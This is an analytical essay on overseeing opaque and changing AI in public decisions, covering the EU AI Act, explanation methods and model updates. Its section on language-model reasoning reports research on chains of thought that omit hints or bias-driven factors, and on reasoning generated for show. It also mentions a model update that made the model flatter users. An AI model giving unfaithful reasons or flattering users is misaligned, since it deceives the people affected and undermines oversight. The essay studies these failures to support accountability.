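# Whether opaque and changing AI systems can be overseen under the rule of law and democracy

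## The question and the argument for a negative answer

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and intervening when it errs or breaks a rule. Governments and companies now use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a loan, whom the police investigate, and which applicants an employer interviews. When an official makes such a decision, constitutional states have established ways to hold the official accountable. The official gives reasons, a court can review them, and elected politicians answer to voters for the policy behind the decision.

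Many AI systems fit these arrangements badly. Some are opaque, meaning that the people who need the reasons for an output cannot discover them. A system's behaviour, or the world it acts on, can also change after the system is tested and authorised. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether oversight can still work.

### One claim, three kinds of system

Suppose a warehouse worker loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. The statute grants the benefit to anyone who paid contributions in at least twelve of the past thirty months. The agency's records show only eleven, because her employer reported nothing for a month she spent on sick leave.

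In a rule-based program, programmers write the statute's conditions as lines of code. The program counts the worker's eleven months, compares them with the required twelve and returns a refusal. Anyone with access to the code can find the comparison that decided the case. If the worker brings a payslip for the missing month, an official corrects the record and runs the program again, and it returns an approval. Such programs can do a lot of damage when programmers misread the statute, and large ones can be hard to follow, but the reasons for their decisions are written in a form people can read.

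A trained model is fitted to past cases and contains no statute. Suppose the agency wants to find false claims and has 200,000 old claims, each labelled to show whether investigators later found a false statement. The model is a function *f* with many adjustable numbers *θ*, its parameters. Training represents each old claim as a list of values *x* (length of employment, sector, earlier claims and so on), compares the function's output with the label, and adjusts *θ* slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The agency then runs the worker's claim through the trained function and gets a score, *s = f(x; θ)* = 0.81. This is above the agency's threshold of 0.75, so the agency sends her file to an investigator and delays her payments.

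Every step of that arithmetic is on record. With five parameters, an analyst could probably tell what raised the score, but with a million, no single line of the calculation corresponds to a reason. The score reflects how often investigators found false statements among past claimants with similar records, not anything the worker did. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the United States, similarly observes that administrators can trace an unexpected result from a database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce.

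The score can also change while the worker's circumstances stay the same. If the agency retrains the model on newer claims, *θ* changes, and the same file might score 0.68 and go straight to payment. If the agency doesn't retrain it, a wave of warehouse closures may bring in claimants unlike those in the old data and make the model less accurate, a problem engineers call drift.

The newest kind of system uses a general-purpose model that was not built for benefits decisions. This is typically a large language model, a network that a company has trained on vast amounts of text and then adapted to follow instructions. To make it an agent, developers connect it to other software in a loop. The model can output a command, such as a search of the contribution register. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces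 a final answer. In the worker's case, the agent might retrieve the eleven months, open a letter from the employer about the sick leave, search the agency's guidance and draft a refusal with a fluent paragraph of reasons. The model generates that paragraph too, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the refusal. A second run on the same file may take different steps. The agent's behaviour depends on the model, the written instructions, the tools and the documents, so a change to any of them can change the result. The company supplying the model can make such a change without the agency's involvement.

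All three kinds of system can be used as decision support, where a caseworker makes the formal decision. If no person is meaningfully involved, the outcome is an automated decision.

### How widely governments use these systems

The best public count comes from the United States, where agencies must report their uses of AI to the White House Office of Management and Budget. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the inventory updated in April 2026 lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as "high-impact", including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The Pentagon and the intelligence services do not have to report. Some entries are not working systems, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number that agencies had deployed or piloted at 1,818.

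The total's growth rate is less certain. Government Executive reports a one-year rise of 105% and Brookings reports 69%, mainly because they start from different 2024 totals (1,757 for Government Executive and an implied total of roughly 2,130 for Brookings). Many entries concern back-office work, but 17 of the Social Security Administration's uses, about half of its list, support public services and benefits processing.

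The test for labeling a system "high-impact" has also changed. Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the test to systems that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings could match 32 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024 and downgraded in 2025, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision. A fraud score that only sends a claim to an investigator could drop out of the category for the same reason. Among the high-impact systems in operation, more than 85% lacked some of the required information on safeguards such as testing before deployment, monitoring and appeals. Those safeguards may still exist, but outsiders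 cannot tell.

Often the agency did not build the system either. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems whose origin the inventory gives. European law has terms for these two roles that are useful elsewhere too. The provider develops a system, and the deployer uses it.

### The two European laws

The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, takes the approach of product safety law. It bans a few practices outright, imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots, sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, among them employment, credit, policing, migration and, at point 5(a), eligibility for public benefits. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible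 (Article 14). Before sale or first use, they must also carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Providers of benefits systems do this check themselves; among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside body. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it runs.

Most of these high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The bans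 have applied since February 2025, apart from some additions, and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. A high-risk system already in use on the new dates comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a scoring model in 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the high-risk duties apply.

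How the Act treats the warehouse worker's claim depends on what the software does with it. *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, classifies a system that recommends granting or refusing unemployment benefit as high-risk, even though a case handler receives the recommendation. A system that flags applications for a fraud check is also high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend payment. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claimant is high-risk too, but one that only supplies facts, such as the claimant's age, is exempt. The rule-based program probably falls outside the Act altogether, since the Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people.

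The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. Because it governs personal data, it covers the worker's claim whether or not the software counts as AI. It works mainly by giving rights to individuals. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. Other articles entitle people to see the data an organisation holds on them and, for such automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". Independent national authorities enforce the regulation and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is more. The AI Act leaves these rights in place.

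### The sceptical argument

Both laws assume that oversight of these systems is possible. The case against that assumption runs as follows.

1. Those who exercise power over people must answer for it, under law and to the public.
2. Answering requires finding out why a decision was made and whether the system that made it is the one that was approved.
3. Opacity blocks the inquiry into why, and change after approval blocks the inquiry into whether it is the same system.
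4. Adding a human reviewer does not restore either inquiry.

Therefore, nobody can meaningfully oversee opaque and changing systems.

Premise 1 is an old principle that few people reject for the state, though how far a bank or an employer owes the public an answer is more contested. The philosopher John Danaher bases it on political legitimacy, the property that coercive public procedures need to have rightful authority over people's lives. His paper *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do and understand, and builds on an argument by David Estlund about rule by experts. If good outcomes make a procedure legitimate, and some group knows better than others how to reach them, then it seems that this group should decide. If algorithms take the place of the experts, the same reasoning favours handing decisions to them,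 even though this would reduce public participation and comprehension.

A critic of premise 1 would accept that trade. On a purely instrumental view of legitimacy, a benefits system that pays the right people faster than officials did has legitimate authority, however little people can find out about how it works. Danaher replies that if only outcomes mattered, cruelty to witnesses could also be justified if it produced more accurate verdicts, and holds that both procedure and outcome count. That seems right, but it leaves open how much understanding a society should give up for a given gain in accuracy.

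Work in administrative law supports the premise about what answering requires. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, treats "scrutability" as a precondition of accountability, because nobody can review, contest or punish government action that they cannot understand or attribute to anyone. Caputo divides scrutability into whether outsiders can understand the reasons and evidence behind a decision and whether they can identify the official or institution responsible.

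One reply is that premise 2 confuses the cause of a decision with its justification. A tribunal checks whether the facts and the law support an official's decision, without examining the official's brain, and it could check a machine's output in the same way. This works well for the refusal at eleven months, since anyone can count the months again. It works much less well for the fraud score, because no fact available on the day of the decision can confirm or refute an 81% likelihood. A person who wants to dispute the score therefore has to ask how it was produced.

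Premise 3 makes two factual claims, and a system may satisfy only one of them. A frozen neural network is opaque but stable, while a rulebook that programmers edit every week is readable but changing. On opacity, sceptics can point to a Dutch case over SyRI, a government system for predicting welfare fraud. JURIST's *How AI Systems Threaten to Erode the Rule of Law* reports that the District Court of The Hague acknowledged it could not answer several of the legal questions before it because it lacked information about the system. This is strong evidence that opacity can prevent a court from answering legal questions, though the obstacle in this case was missing information, and the state can fix secrecy more easily than complexity.

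*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials at six German agencies. Data protection, security and other compliance teams stepped in at particular events, such as a new project, a new kind of data or a new feature, and the officials did not generally treat governance as continuing after approval. Six interviews in one country cannot show how common this pattern is. But where oversight works this way, a provider could update a system on its own servers without anyone having to review the change.

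Engineers and lawyers who attack premise 3 say that opacity and uncontrolled change are choices, because an agency can buy a simpler model, keep logs, and refuse updates it has not tested. Caputo shares this view while accepting that scrutability is necessary, and proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update large enough to amount to a change in the rule the system applies would require a new legal procedure. The objection depends on whether the simpler or frozen system does the job well enough, and whether anyone can say in advance which updates are large enough to require that procedure.

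Premise 4 is an objection to the most common remedy, which is to have a person check the output. Danaher borrows three terms from the debate on military robots. A human "in the loop" must give the command, a human "on the loop" can override the machine, and a system with the human "out of the loop" runs alone. Danaher observes that even humans in or on the loop may be poorly equipped to second-guess an output when the factors behind it are too complex for people to understand. The investigator who receives the worker's file with a score of 0.81 can look for a false statement, but cannot tell whether the score was sound. The European Commission, for example, relies on human review when it exempts software that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision from the high-risk duties, because the case handler must review the relevant information in the original reports.

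Whether reviewers do such work properly is an empirical question, and one reply is that they might under conditions such as having time, training and the authority to overrule. Another reply is that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. An audit of thousands of decisions might restore the two inquiries even if no individual reviewer can, and so might a public body with the power to refuse or withdraw a system. The sceptic therefore has to show that these institutions fail as well.

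## Why the reasons for an AI decision can be hard to find

In the 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. An organisation may keep a system secret, the people who need the reasons may lack the training to read it, or the system may be a learned model that even its engineers cannot follow. Whether opacity blocks the inquiry into why a decision was made, as premise 3 of the sceptical argument holds, depends a good deal on which of these sources is involved.

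The remedy for secrecy is disclosure to the public, a court or an auditor. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate secrecy about a system's existence from secrecy about how it works, and note that neither is unique to machine learning. A company can also hide a paper scoring sheet. Companies withhold scoring methods as trade secrets, or because people who know the methods might game them, and ordinary transparency law does not always make them disclose these methods. Verfassungsblog's *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making* (2022) points out that freedom-of-information rights cover only information that an authority already holds, so they cannot produce an explanation that nobody has written down. The GDPR right to see one's own data has limits that protect trade secrets. A legislature could close these gaps in the law.

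People who lack the expertise to understand a program need an expert's help. If the benefits agency published the source code of its rule-based program, the warehouse worker probably could not read it, but a programmer could tell her which line led the program to refuse her claim. Experts cost money, and Selbst and Barocas warn that some training in programming may not be enough to make sense of source code. Still, courts already rely on experts for medical and financial evidence.

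Neither remedy helps much with a learned model like the one that scored the worker's claim. Selbst and Barocas call such a model "inscrutable" because its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for people to inspect in practice. Their minimum test, taken from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, is whether a person can work out in their head what the model would do with a given case. That is easy if every extra month of employment lowers the score by the same amount. It gets harder if extra months lower the score for the first year and raise it afterwards, if the score jumps at day 90, or if the effect of employment depends on sixty other factors.

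### Clear rules that make no sense

A model can also be easy to follow without giving a reason people would accept. Suppose the agency's model adds 0.1 to the fraud score of anyone who files a claim between two and four in the morning. Anyone can understand this rule and check that the agency applied it correctly, but nobody can say why the hour should matter. Claims filed at that hour may come from organised fraudsters who file by computer, or from warehouse staff coming off a night shift.

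Selbst and Barocas call such rules "nonintuitive" and argue that participants in the debate about explanation have confused them with inscrutable ones. A better description of the model would not help, because the description is already complete. People still need a justification for the rules, which Selbst and Barocas would seek in how developers built the model, including the alternatives they considered and dropped and the constraints they worked under. The dossier that Caputo proposes for government systems could include some of this information.

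They are also wary of relying on intuition. People can intuitively recognise rules that are obviously fine or obviously bad, but machine learning is most valuable where it finds patterns nobody expected, and those just look strange. Requiring causal relationships would not help much, since the causes of human behaviour can be as strange as any correlation. A tribunal reviewing the early-morning rule would therefore need evidence from the agency, such as how many night-time claims were false and how many came from honest shift workers.

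### How explanation methods assign reasons

When a model is too complex to read, analysts usually calculate an explanation after the decision. Many popular methods score each factor in the case by how much it contributed to the output. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 methods all simulate removing factors and record how the output changes. The methods differ in how they remove a factor, which output they track, and how they summarise the results.

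A simple hypothetical model shows why the summary matters. It refuses a claim if the claimant opened a new bank account in the past month (A) and an employer failed to report at least one month of work (B), and pays the claim otherwise. The worker's file has both factors, so the model refuses. If *v* is the model's output when only the listed factors are present, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for a payment, then *v*(A, B) = 1, while *v*(A), *v*(B) and *v*(nothing) are all 0.

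One way to score the factors is to start with both present and remove one. Without A the claim goes through, so A scores *v*(A, B) − *v*(B) = 1, and B also scores 1. Another way is to start with neither and add one. Adding A alone changes nothing, so A scores *v*(A) − *v*(nothing) = 0, and so does B.

A more elaborate calculation, the Shapley value, comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes when added. In this case, the factor added first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so A and B each get ½.

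All three calculations are correct, so the reason the agency gives the worker depends on which method it chooses. It could truthfully tell her that her new bank account was decisive, that it made no difference on its own, or that it accounted for half of the refusal.

Shapley values have a good claim to be the fair answer, and a widely used method called SHAP estimates them. They are the only scores that meet a short list of conditions, for example that the scores add up to the total change in output and that a factor with no effect gets zero. But they can hide what a claimant most needs to know. Compare the model above with one that refuses a claim if *either* factor is present, again for a file that has both:

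| Rule | Remove one factor | Add one factor to an empty case | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if A and B are both present | 1 each | 0 each | ½ each |
| Refuse if A or B is present | 0 each | 1 each | ½ each |

Under the "both" rule, the worker wins if she disproves either factor. Under the "either" rule, she has to disprove both. Her Shapley values are the same in the two cases, so she cannot tell from them whether disproving one factor is enough.

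Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, measured how often factors with nearly identical scores affect a decision in different ways. Oh's method calculates a factor's effect on its own and in the full case, then labels how the factor acts. A factor would count as "amplified" by another if the decision requires both, and as "redundant" if either is enough. On real datasets, between 45% and 57% of pairs of factors with nearly identical SHAP scores received different labels. In tests where Oh knew the true logic, the labels for trained models matched it 95% of the time, so explanations can improve on a single score per factor.

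Someone also has to decide what removing a factor means. A trained model usually needs a value for every factor, so removed values are often replaced with values from other people. Suppose half of the comparison group has a new bank account, a tenth has an unreported month, and the two are unrelated. The "both" model refuses 5% of this group, so *v*(nothing) = 0.05. Keeping only the worker's new account (A) gives *v*(A) = 0.1, and keeping only her unreported month (B) gives *v*(B) = 0.5. The Shapley value of A is then the average of 0.1 − 0.05 and 1 − 0.5, or 0.275, and the same method gives B 0.675. The unreported month now looks like the main reason. If the agency compares her with a group with these two rates reversed, the scores swap, although neither her file nor the model has changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also notes that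 the definition of *v* substantially affects the scores.

If a decision depended on only two factors, an agency could print the rule instead of scoring each factor. Thirty yes-or-no factors have more than a billion combinations, so some kind of summary is unavoidable. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods of producing such summaries on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners its researchers interviewed, 84% had encountered this problem in their daily work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that in this research, the median correlation between different methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.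 It also cites a proof that no method of this type can meet another set of reasonable requirements at once, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this ambiguity does the most harm when the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposed interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, as do doctors and a software company building a diagnostic tool together. A bank that has turned down a customer does not want to give the most informative explanation, because the customer may use it to challenge the decision.

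The bank also makes most of the choices that determine the explanation. It picks the explanation method and its settings, shapes the model, and picks a comparison group if the method needs one. To illustrate the choice of method, Bordt and colleagues ran four methods on one model's prediction about one person, using a standard dataset on income. One method gave a large weight to the first of twelve factors, while another ranked the ninth highest. The bank could therefore choose the explanation that is hardest to contest without lying. An examiner could not catch this by comparing the explanation with the true reason, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its decision. Bordt and colleagues concluded that a society unwilling to give the bank this discretion would have to forbid opaque models in favour of ones that people can read.

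They were writing about a draft of the AI Act, and later research has mostly strengthened the technical side of their argument. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that, across 24 datasets, models with identical predictions could produce substantially different scores for the same factors. The scores tended to agree only between models of the same family, such as two tree-based models. The differences need not be errors, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways. An agency that chooses between two equally accurate models is therefore also choosing which reasons it will give claimants.

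From a regulatory standpoint, the conclusion that only a ban on opaque models would remove the discretion seems too strong to me, or at least it leaves out an option.

 

A regulator could fix the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance, much as accounting rules fix how a company values its inventory. That would remove much of the bank's discretion, but the bank would still choose the model, and the prescribed method would be only one of several defensible ones.

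### Models that people can read

Suppose the agency replaces its fraud model with a scorecard. A new bank account adds two points, each unreported month adds one, and any claim with three or more points goes to an investigator. The worker has three points. She can check the total herself and reduce it to two by bringing the payslip for the missing month. Nobody has to choose an explanation method, because the scorecard fully shows how the system reached its result. The statistician Alex Reinhart argues in *Interpretable and explainable models* (2019) that people can challenge a clear rule when it is obviously wrong or biased, but have no avenue for due process when nobody can examine how accurate predictions are made.

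An agency can test the common objection that simple models are less accurate by training a linear model and a neural network on the same old claims and testing both on newer ones. If the two make the same predictions, the agency loses no accuracy by using the linear model. If the neural network is better, the agency at least knows how much accuracy it would gain by giving up readable reasons.

Readable models have other limits. A scorecard with three hundred lines is too long to be readable in practice, and an agency can keep a short one secret. Selbst and Barocas add that a simple model may still rely on relationships that make no sense to anyone, as with the early-morning rule. Readable models also work best when experts have already turned each case into meaningful factors such as length of employment, which is common in areas like credit. Employers' letters and medical reports do not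 arrive in that form, and agencies are likely to use language models for them.

### Reasons that language models write

Many language models generate a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, before they produce an answer and the reasons that accompany it. If that passage reliably reflected what produced the answer, much of the opacity problem would disappear.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers give it a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint pointing to one answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. When the hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. Reasoning that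 left out the hint tended to be longer, so officials cannot assume that a longer explanation is more complete.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The share of altered answers in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The exact percentages are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, but that difference is too small to explain the 50-point spread between models.

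Young also searched each response's chain of thought and final answer for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that keeps only the final answer would therefore lose much of the evidence about what influenced the model. If the provider withholds the chain of thought from the agency, secrecy is again part of the problem.

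Answering exam questions with planted hints is very different from deciding a benefits claim. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having seven language models decide on job interviews, loans and university places. For each factor tested, another language model wrote two versions of every application, intended to differ only in that factor. The researchers measured how often the decision changed between versions and, when it did, whether the model's reasoning mentioned the factor.

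Across 2,500 applications in the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants an average of 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified them as members of a minority religion rather than the majority one. The model cited religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one version but decided that a good credit record outweighed the debt in the other. An applicant who rebutted the point about debt might have been contesting a reason that did not decide the case.

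The loan applications were synthetic, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the paired versions may have differed in ways the researchers did not intend. The size and direction of the effects could easily differ in a current system. The unmentioned effects of gender and race favoured women and minority applicants, which many people would not have guessed. The important result for opacity is that plausible written reasons can leave out a factor that changes decisions.

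Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought may help people monitor a model even if it does not match the model's internal computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour they are worried about. That standard is reasonable for spotting problems across thousands of runs, but poor for telling the worker why the agency refused her claim.

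### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a network as it runs instead of relying on the text it generates. One technique, probing, uses those numbers to predict the model's behaviour, such as which answer it will give. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites probing work on "reasoning theater", in which models had already settled on an answer but went on generating reasoning for show. The reasoning generated after that point cannot have produced the answer.

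Researchers can also look for causes by identifying an internal pattern that corresponds to, say, an applicant's race, altering it, and seeing whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite 2025 work by Karvonen and Marks as confirming that internal representations of demographic traits cause biases similar to the ones they found.

These techniques can expose a misleading explanation or show that a particular factor had an effect, but they fall well short of listing everything that produced a given decision. They also require access to the model's internals, which a provider may refuse. Caputo suggests that interpretability may eventually allow checks that are impossible with human administrators, but he presents this as more speculative than the rest of his proposals.

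### How far opacity blocks the inquiry

The part of premise 3 about opacity is false as a general claim about AI systems. Disclosure can deal with secrecy, and expert help can deal with a lack of expertise. For many decisions based on a table of facts, an agency can use a model that people can read. If it uses an opaque model where a readable one would work just as well, the agency itself has made the reasons for its decisions hard to find.

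The premise is much stronger for large neural networks, especially language models that work from documents. The 2024 journal editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* concludes that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts. The evidence on explanation methods and written reasoning supports that conclusion if complete oversight requires a full and unique set of reasons for each output.

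A legal challenge often doesn't require knowing everything that led to a decision. The worker may only want to know whether the sick leave mentioned in her employer's letter counted against her. Someone with access to the system can remove the mention, run the claim again several times, and compare the results, without understanding anything about the parameters. This is essentially how Arcuschin and colleagues detected the effect of religion. But somebody has to suspect a factor before it can be tested. Opacity is therefore a bigger obstacle to finding everything that led to a decision than to finding out whether a particular factor mattered. Even testing a single factor is possible only if the agency can still run the version of the system that decided the claim.

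## Why approval of one version does not cover the next

To rerun the warehouse worker's claim, the agency needs the whole system as it was on the day of the decision, including its settings and written instructions. Any of these parts can change after approval, and so can the incoming claims.

### How systems change

Drift occurs when the cases a system handles change while the system stays the same. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the alert was giving false alarms. Caputo sees a similar risk in benefits, where a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims may do badly on claims involving long COVID.

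Developers usually correct drift by retraining, but this produces a different model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of an employer that regularly retrains a hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind as the old, yet accuracy may shift between demographic groups. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) adds that a test of one saved version does not describe the next, even if developers make both by the same procedure. Some systems learn continuously from feedback as they run, so there may never be a finished new version to test.

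Suppliers also update the models that other organisations' software runs on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started flattering users and endorsing whatever they wrote. OpenAI later said its pre-release tests had generally looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. An agency that builds on a supplier's model risks this kind of change unless its contract lets it stay on a fixed version.

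Changes to instructions or settings can alter how an AI system behaves without changing the model's parameters. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's written instructions. Changing a setting such as a threshold can matter just as much. If the benefits agency raises its fraud threshold from 0.75 to 0.85, the worker's score of 0.81 no longer delays her payments.

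Agents can vary from task to task without anyone deciding to change them. If the benefits agent keeps notes from earlier cases, its draft for the worker may depend on whose file it handled before hers. Schnurr also points out that an agent connected to an organisation's systems may start contributing to a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, that nobody chose to use it for.

### Certificates, appeals and responsibility

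A certificate describes a system at one moment, so someone has to judge how long the certificate remains valid. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients. During an outbreak, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers also change the system. Overall accuracy holds steady. The provider insists the system is still the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

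If a patient were harmed, the provider and the hospital could each blame the other's changes. Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A hospital that does this by accident may lack the documents and staff to meet those duties.

The European Commission's threshold for treating a modified general-purpose model as new is a third of the computation used to train the original, according to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that the Commission expects few modifiers to meet this threshold and become providers. But computation is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. The change to Grok's instructions, for example, required no training.

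Updates also complicate appeals. Suppose the worker appeals after six months, and the agency runs her file through the current model and gets 0.68. From that score, the tribunal can learn how the agency would treat her today, but not why it delayed her payments in the spring. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, study this problem, which arises when even expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different output for the same input. Sometimes nobody recorded what changed. In other cases, the people who need the records cannot get them in time or cannot understand them.

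*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for AI agents that handle credit applications. The lender would keep the model's parameters fixed, let only the surrounding software change, and store with each decision a short code that identifies the model. This part of the proposal is untested, since the accompanying simulation contained no model. The code would also only identify the version, so to rerun a decision the lender would still need a working copy of the model and the instructions and documents the model used that day.

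### An update that corrects 2,500 errors and adds 1,500

Suppose the agency's system decides 100,000 claims and gets 5,000 wrong. The provider offers an update, and the agency runs both versions on the same files:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 93,500 | 1,500 | 95,000 |
| Old version wrong | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Total | 96,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |

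The error rate falls from 5% to 4%, or from 5,000 errors to 4,000, but 1,500 people whom the old version treated correctly now get a wrong decision. Nobody can tell this from the totals alone, because an update that corrected 1,000 errors and added none would also leave 4,000, as would one that corrected all 5,000 and added 4,000 others. To tell these updates apart, someone has to compare the two versions' decisions on each file and know the right answer.

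The harm to the 1,500 people depends on how the agency uses the update. If the agency reassesses people who already receive benefits, some of them lose money they were entitled to. If it applies the update only to new claims, nobody loses an existing payment, but the people affected will probably never learn that the old version would have decided their claims correctly.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

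Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified legally becomes a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

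If the benefits provider's original documents described yearly retraining and promised accuracy of at least 94%, the update is a planned change within the stated limits, and the 1,500 new errors do not trigger a new assessment. If the documents did not mention retraining, the result is less clear, and the legal definition contains no number that would settle it. The provider could argue that compliance is unaffected because accuracy has gone up. Schnurr suggests that guidance should also count significant changes in outputs or bias, which might cover an update that reverses 4,000 decisions.

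Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. The incentive to define it broadly is stronger for benefits systems, because their providers carry out the assessment themselves. The same company can write a broad description of future changes and later decide that an update fits it. Continuous change makes the word "foreseen" harder to apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Commission has not said whether unpredictable drift within known bounds counts as foreseen.

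The definition also applies to each system separately. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set how sensitive its alarms are afterwards. A planned update improves the first program's accuracy for elderly patients. The second program then receives ratings on a different scale from the one its provider tested, so its alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed that program.

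### Monitoring after sale

The Act also requires post-market monitoring, in which providers collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life and check that it still complies. This covers drift, which falls outside the definition of substantial modification because the system itself has not changed. Such monitoring also differs from checking individual outputs. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, while a system designer watches for drift across many cases and eventually retrains the model. The radiologist may never see enough cases to notice the trend.

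A monitor that tracks the overall error rate would record the benefits update as an improvement. Even calculating that rate requires the provider to know which decisions were wrong. A wrongful refusal that nobody appeals looks the same in the data as a correct one, so the provider would have to pay someone to investigate a sample of closed files.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a finer kind of monitoring. A provider would measure several qualities of the system over time, such as accuracy and robustness, and convert the measurements into a few discrete levels. A drop to a lower level would prompt action, but small fluctuations within a level would not. In their simplified example, the boundaries for accuracy are 68% and 90%, which would put both versions of the benefits system, at 95% and 96%, in the top level. Ferrario and Hatherley also add a second set of thresholds for telling users about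 changes that matter within a level. They leave the choice of measures to each case. For the benefits update, the most useful measure would be the number of claims that the old version decided correctly and the new one gets wrong.

### Change plans approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's earlier framework for these plans had two parts: a list of the changes the maker expected to make and an account of how it would test and control them. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that, under the FDA's non-binding guidance, makers should record, but not implement, a change that fails its acceptance criteria.

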